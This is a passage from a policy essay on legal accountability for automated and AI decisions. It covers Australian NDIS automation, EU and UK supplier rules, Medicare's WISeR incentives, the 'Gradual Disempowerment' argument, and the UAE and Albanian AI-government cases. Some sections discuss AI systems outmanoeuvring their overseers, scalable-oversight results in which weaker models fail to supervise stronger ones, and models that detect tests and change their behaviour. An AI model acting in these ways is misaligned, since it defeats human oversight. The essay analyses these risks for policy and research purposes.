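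The commentary accepts that a computer can be better than a person at a complicated calculation, but objects that an evaluative decision has no single right answer. Suppose two people with the same diagnosis ask for help with washing, but one lives with a frail husband who can no longer lift her. Someone has to decide how much help it is fair to expect from him. A rule could set an age limit for husbands, but this would be a crude substitute for that judgement.

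The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) promises protections and requirements for automation. The Human Technology Institute (2026) raised concerns about the chief executive's power to substitute a different decision and about "hidden limitations" on reviews. People with Disability Australia went further and asked for a ban on automated decisions in its *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

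The bill had reached the Senate by 18 August. Amendments moved that day included a ban on providers offering disabled people inducements to use more services, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). If Parliament passes the automation powers before the general framework is ready, the framework will have to fit around them.

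### Duties on suppliers

An institution can be legally responsible for a supplier's system that it has no power to change. A bank can't repair AWS's address software or retrain a model it rents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, therefore lets financial regulators oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Regulators named the first 19 in November 2025. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is making AI models.

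European regulators can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or refuses an inspection, for up to six months. They can't fine a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the supplier, but this threat is hard to believe if thousands of banks would have to move at once.

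Britain has a similar law, but it applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. Regulation Tomorrow reports that in April the Treasury was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. For important services, the EU Act requires banks to secure rights to inspect the supplier and a transition period if they leave. A second US memorandum from April 2025, M-25-22, directs federal agencies to seek terms that make it easier to move their data and models elsewhere. Another, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A small town buying a chatbot has far less bargaining power than a federal agency and may have to accept the supplier's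 standard terms.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to test them, document them and design them so that people can oversee them. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each EU country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

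People harmed by an AI system's decision may not be able to claim compensation from its maker. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money someone loses because a model wrongly refused her a loan or a benefit.

### Paying contractors from savings

How a supplier earns its money may influence its behaviour more than its legal duties do. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is testing this in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model began on 1 January 2026 and runs until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model RFA* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. It operates in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington.

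Six technology companies check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules and receive a percentage of the savings, according to DLA Piper (2026). Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim checked before Medicare pays. When a claim is checked before payment, the company may earn money for denying it under the coverage rules, according to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*. CMS calculates the company's payment by taking the amount Medicare would have paid, applying a discount and a payment rate, and adjusting the result for the company's accuracy and speed.

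The effect depends on how often someone discovers a wrongful denial. Let $A$ be the value of a claim, $g$ the contractor's share after all adjustments, $d$ the chance that a wrongful denial comes to light, and $c$ what the contractor then loses. A wrongful denial is unprofitable only if

$$dc > gA$$

Suppose a contractor earns 10% of the value of each claim it denies, or $100 on a $1,000 claim. If one wrongful denial in ten is discovered, the penalty for each discovery has to exceed $1,000 to make wrongful denials unprofitable. Detection could plausibly be that rare without good audits. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of denials by private Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, although they won more than 80% of those appeals.

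Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* describes safeguards, including the normal appeals and a requirement that a human clinician review every denial, but still identifies a risk that contractors will deny necessary care. A clinician who works for the contractor is competent to object, but the contractor gains from denials. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises to act on problems with accuracy, timeliness or transparency.

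The agency justifies the programme by pointing out that waste accounts for an estimated 25% of health spending. Doctors also have a financial interest, because they earn more when they provide more treatment. Paying contractors a flat fee for each review would give them no reason to deny good claims, but it would also give them little reason to look hard for bad ones. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use the treatments covered. A wrongful denial saves Medicare as much as a correct one, so the agency can't tell from savings alone whether the programme works. It would also need independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

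### Paperwork and deterrence

Critics argue that such rules produce documents instead of safer systems. The cases in finance partly support this argument, because a checklist would have recorded a control in each one. TSB had written assurances from its supplier, Merrill Lynch had a limit on orders, and Citigroup had hundreds of warnings.

| Failure | Who paid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's runaway orders, 2012 | The firm | $12 million |
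| JPMorgan's London trading losses, 2012 | The bank | About $920 million |
| Merrill Lynch's order limits, 2012–14 | The firm | $12.5 million |
| TSB's computer move, 2018 | The bank | £48.65 million |
| TSB's computer move, 2018 | Carlos Abarca | £81,620 |
| Citigroup's mistaken sale, 2022 | The firm | £61.6 million in Britain |

Regulators did impose penalties for controls that existed on paper but had not worked, but only after the damage. None of these failures involved modern AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruiter's guide that predates the FCA's October examples, notes that no enforcement case had yet set a precedent for senior managers' oversight of AI. A broker could test its limits before an accident by entering an absurd order on a test system and checking whether the controls block it.

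The other objection is that personal liability deters managers from using good systems. A manager who replaces error-prone clerks with a better model may get little credit for the mistakes it avoids, but could lose her career over one it makes. In 2025 the British government proposed halving the burden of the senior managers regime, partly because firms complained about its cost. A vague standard can deter more than a strict one, because managers don't know how much checking is enough.

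Yet 86% of the British financial firms surveyed in 2026 use AI, so the regime has not stopped firms from using it. It may have slowed riskier uses, since only 2% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire have agents with broad autonomy. Parliament may have wanted some of that caution. A manager who has tested a system in the FCA's AI Live Testing programme should also find it easier to show that she took reasonable steps.

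Government officials usually face less risk of personal punishment than managers in finance. If a court orders an agency to compensate people, taxpayers pay, and the official who approved the system may have moved to another job. The British regulator could fine Abarca after he left TSB, whereas Australia's Public Service Commission could not punish Robodebt officials who had left the public service.

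## The argument that institutions lose control gradually

Fines and personal liability only work if the people in charge of an institution can still change what it does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose this ability, even if no AI system ever disobeys its owner. The argument covers the economy, culture and states.

1. Governments serve people partly because they depend on them for taxes, work, military service and everyday compliance.
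2. AI can take over more and more of this work, so governments will need people less.
3. Governments and companies that hand work to AI will outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones will follow.
4. Human checks such as elections, courts and officials' discretion become weaker as fewer people take part in what the state does or understand it.
5. By the time people want to reverse the change, they may have too little power left to do so.

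The evidence for the first premise is historical. Rulers who needed soldiers and skilled workers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to "rentier states", whose governments are funded by oil or similar income and so need less from their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have similar reasons to ignore voters.

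Political scientists disagree about how much oil money affects democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian over the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil has hindered democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that established courts and elections can survive as a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers.

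The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild version, crime is low, public services are fast and elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. In the severe version, people can no longer get basic necessities.

### Takeovers, inertia and gradual loss

In a gradual loss of control, people with ordinary motives approve every step, whereas in a sudden loss, one AI system or a coordinated group of them outmanoeuvres the people in charge. A method that made each AI system follow its owner's instructions could therefore prevent a sudden loss of control without preventing a gradual one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual" differently, to describe small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does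 not require such an event.

Bureaucratic inertia also differs from loss of control. A welfare agency may keep a confusing form for twenty years because nobody bothers to redesign it, but its staff could do so in a week if a minister insisted. An agency that has lost control might be fast and modern, yet unable to carry out the minister's order.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper argues that people can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people) can cause the loss. Even fixed-rule software can contribute. In Australia's jobseeker system, such software kept cancelling payments under the old rule for more than two years after Parliament changed the law. Officials eventually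 stopped the cancellations, so the case shows a temporary loss of control over one rule. The argument that institutions lose control gradually requires such losses to become harder to correct as AI takes over more work.

### Whether staff lose their skills

The best-known evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's skills comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study covered two three-month periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

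AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

Neither study followed an institution for years. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came closer in 2023 with a case study of an accounting firm that stopped using its software for managing fixed assets, then discovered that its accountants no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves. The software was conventional automation, not AI, so the case is evidence about long reliance on any system.

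An agency can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose 100 caseworkers can calculate benefits by hand, 12% of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only the software. After $n$ years, the number who still know how is

$$100 \times 0.88^n$$

or about 53 after five years and 28 after ten. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process can start before the software works, because people stop learning a skill, and employers stop teaching it, once they expect AI to take it over.

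Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. Few people can work out a square root on paper, but calculators are reliable enough that they don't need to. The loss matters when staff who use AI are also expected to catch its mistakes or take over when it fails. There seems to be no long-term study of whether AI has weakened those abilities in a public agency.

### How fast institutions delegate

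The argument also depends on institutions handing over decisions faster than they learn to supervise them. So far, most have handed over very little. Only 2% of the British financial firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire have agents with broad autonomy. The 2024 survey also reported 2%, but that was the share of AI uses that made decisions fully autonomously, so the two figures can't show whether delegation has grown.

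Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better data, from programmers who use its agent Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with monitoring the agent, which is not necessarily a weaker form of control.

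Programmers can test code before they use it and restore an earlier version if it fails. A benefits office that did the same would still discover some mistakes only after a claimant had missed a rent payment. No government appears to publish a regular count of the decisions its systems make without human approval, so nobody can say how fast delegation to these systems is growing.

### Judging systems that outperform their overseers

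In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker language models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including debates and a search for hidden flaws in code. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. When the stronger model was rated 400 points above its supervisor, supervision succeeded in about 52% of debates but in only 9% to 14% of rounds in the other three games.

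These results support the worry that human checks will weaken, but the supervisors in the games were models and the stronger side was trying to win. Institutions can also often wait for the outcome, which the supervisors in the games could not do. A finance ministry doesn't need to understand a forecasting model to see, a year later, whether its GDP forecast was right. Supervision is much harder if the outcome takes decades, or if experts disagree about what a good outcome would be, as with a pension reform.

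There is less evidence from real institutions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six ways of governing AI, from American courts' rules on sentencing tools to AI companies' voluntary commitments. It suggests that disclosure helps less as the gap in ability between a system and its overseers grows, partly because some recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. One analyst made all the ratings. The companies' commitments are the weakest rules in the sample and also cover some of its most capable systems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of weak rules from the effect of capability.

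### The UAE's plan for AI agents

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers would be assessed partly on how quickly they adopted the technology, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM.

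The UAE's announcement is good evidence that governments feel pressure to delegate. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) quotes the minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, warning that governments that fall behind risk a "widening capability gap". A minister whose performance review depends on speed also has a reason to automate decisions that people should keep making. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs have already set a target of 75%, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

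Legal responsibility has changed much less. Under a framework the Cabinet approved in May, the minister or head of each federal body leads its AI team, so there is a named person to question. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the Cabinet also ordered a law on AI in health at that meeting, covering liability and patients' rights. It mentions no equivalent law for tax or residence permits.

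The agents' work is modest so far. The first four, launched in May, help staff with tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление* reports that the project's first phase consisted of training staff and assessing services, and that some services will start using agents in the next phase. Mira, an assistant that will let the public use government services, is due in March 2027.

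The target may also have become easier to meet. The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of government operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A ministry could meet that target by having an agent draft letters for a caseworker to check. The wording may just be loose, since two days later the crown prince of Dubai was still promising to transform half of government through agents (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). If the government published how many decisions its agents make without approval, outsiders could tell whether the agents were running operations or only assisting staff.

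One part of the plan closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues predicted. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that in September the government unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation and recommend decisions to ministers. Ministers still decide, and they may decide better with more analysis. The arrangement would become worrying if they could no longer explain why they had accepted a recommendation, or rarely heard from anyone who had studied the question independently.

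The UAE is a poor test of whether AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens, because its government never depended on them much. It has large oil revenues and no personal income tax, its federal advisory council is half appointed and half chosen by a restricted electorate, and voters can't remove the ministers responsible if the plan goes badly. Its success would show that agents can deliver services, but not that a democracy would stay democratic while using them.

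### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a bolder announcement than the UAE. On 11 September 2025 he said that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and oversee public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would assess every tender independently and help make tenders "100% free of corruption". EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, describes Diella as a digital avatar of a woman in traditional Albanian costume.

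Diella is not legally a minister. The presidential decrees that formed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages, and the court refused. In its reasons, published on 9 November 2026, the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality. It held that using a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace an official's legal powers, and that the official remains accountable for what the tool does, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court expects institutions to guarantee human oversight and to be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

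The court rejected the request because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports. The ruling therefore does not endorse the appointment. Two dissenting judges would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

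Diella has mostly been a chatbot. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By that September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the procurement project was still in development a year after Rama's announcement.

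By then prosecutors were investigating the state agency that had developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. There was no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself, but the investigation shows why AI may not deliver the promised corruption-free tenders. The people who build and run such a system choose its criteria and control its data, and if they are corrupt, automation could make their influence harder to see. Diella is therefore weak evidence that AI is taking power from officials, and better illustrates how they could use it to conceal their own role in decisions.

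### Objections and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down. These accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked strikes, protests and new laws. He expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect to happen.

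The record of automated decisions partly supports this objection. Australia's ombudsman and Senate have pressed the government to restore human judgement in aged-care assessments. Voters can also help. Australians changed their government in 2022, and the new one set up the Robodebt royal commission within months. But elections are an unreliable remedy. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and two months later the prime minister's party came first in the election.

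Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and resist. They reply that companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for either to restrain them. This is a plausible reason why resistance might fail, but it is not evidence that it will. A better reply is that the successful corrections involved visible harm to identifiable people. Robodebt's victims, for example, received letters demanding money. If an AI adviser gradually narrowed the options that ministers consider, nobody would receive such clear evidence that they had been harmed.

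People also keep the legal authority to take decisions back, as the Albanian court insisted. This is a safeguard, because a parliament can end an automated scheme without having to win any powers back from the software. But legal authority alone doesn't ensure that people can make the decisions themselves. Delegates in Australia's aged-care system formally make every funding decision, yet they have to approve the level that the tool produces. An agency that has lost its records and experienced staff may be legally free to withdraw a system but unable to manage without it.

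Competition can punish careless delegation as well as reward it. Knight Capital lost its independence after its trading software failed. In 2025 Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had promoted its AI assistant as a replacement for hundreds of customer service workers, began hiring people again after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. However, competition corrects a mistake only if the institution bears enough of the damage. Let $s$ be what it saves by removing human checks, $L$ the expected damage, and $b$ the share of the damage it bears itself. Removing the checks pays if

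$$s > bL$$

although it benefits society as a whole only if $s > L$. Suppose a lender saves £1 million a year by removing its reviewers, which causes £3 million of expected damage, mostly to people it wrongly refuses. If the lender bears 20% of that, or £600,000, it still gains by removing them, and its rivals have a reason to do the same. Klarna's customers could go elsewhere, but a welfare claimant has only one government to apply to.

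AI could also help people oversee and challenge decisions. An overseer can use it to search a million documents, and a claimant can use it to write an appeal in minutes. That would be a large gain for people who now give up on appealing, but it could also add to the pressure to automate. If a welfare agency makes 2,000 decisions a day and the share of people who appeal rises from 1% to 10%, the tribunal receives 200 appeals a day instead of 20. A tribunal that can hear only 50 a day will need more judges or software of its own. If it chooses software, a person will be less likely to hear each appeal, even though appeals will be easier to make.

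Finally, human involvement was not always an effective check. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt, sent the head of her department a detailed warning, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Defenders of the argument can reply that her warning later became evidence for the royal commission, and that an AI agent doing her job might never have written it. An institution could require its AI agents to report apparent illegality, but it would also control who received the reports.

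### Evidence that would help settle the question

Several observations would help to show whether institutions are losing control or just using better tools.

| Observation | For the argument | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency runs for a week without its main system | Staff can no longer do essential work, and each yearly test goes worse | Work slows, but staff cope |
| Parliament changes a rule | Automated systems follow the old rule for longer each time | Practice changes on the day the law does |
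| Supervisors plant errors in the system's results | Reviewers catch fewer as the system improves | Reviewers, perhaps with AI tools, catch as many as before |
| An automated system fails badly | The agency can only replace it with another one | The agency can return the work to people if it wants to |
| Taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue | Governments cut schooling and political rights | Spending and rights hold up |

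Some obvious measures would mislead. Without the planted errors, a falling override rate could mean either that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that reviewers are missing more of them. A growing number of agents is hard to interpret unless the count separates those that draft letters from those that stop payments.

An agency could run the first test next month, but the last one may take decades. It requires observing how a democracy treats citizens whose work it no longer needs, and nobody can do that until workers receive a much smaller share of economic output. Kulveit and colleagues put that share at about 60% in the United States, close to where it has been for over a century.
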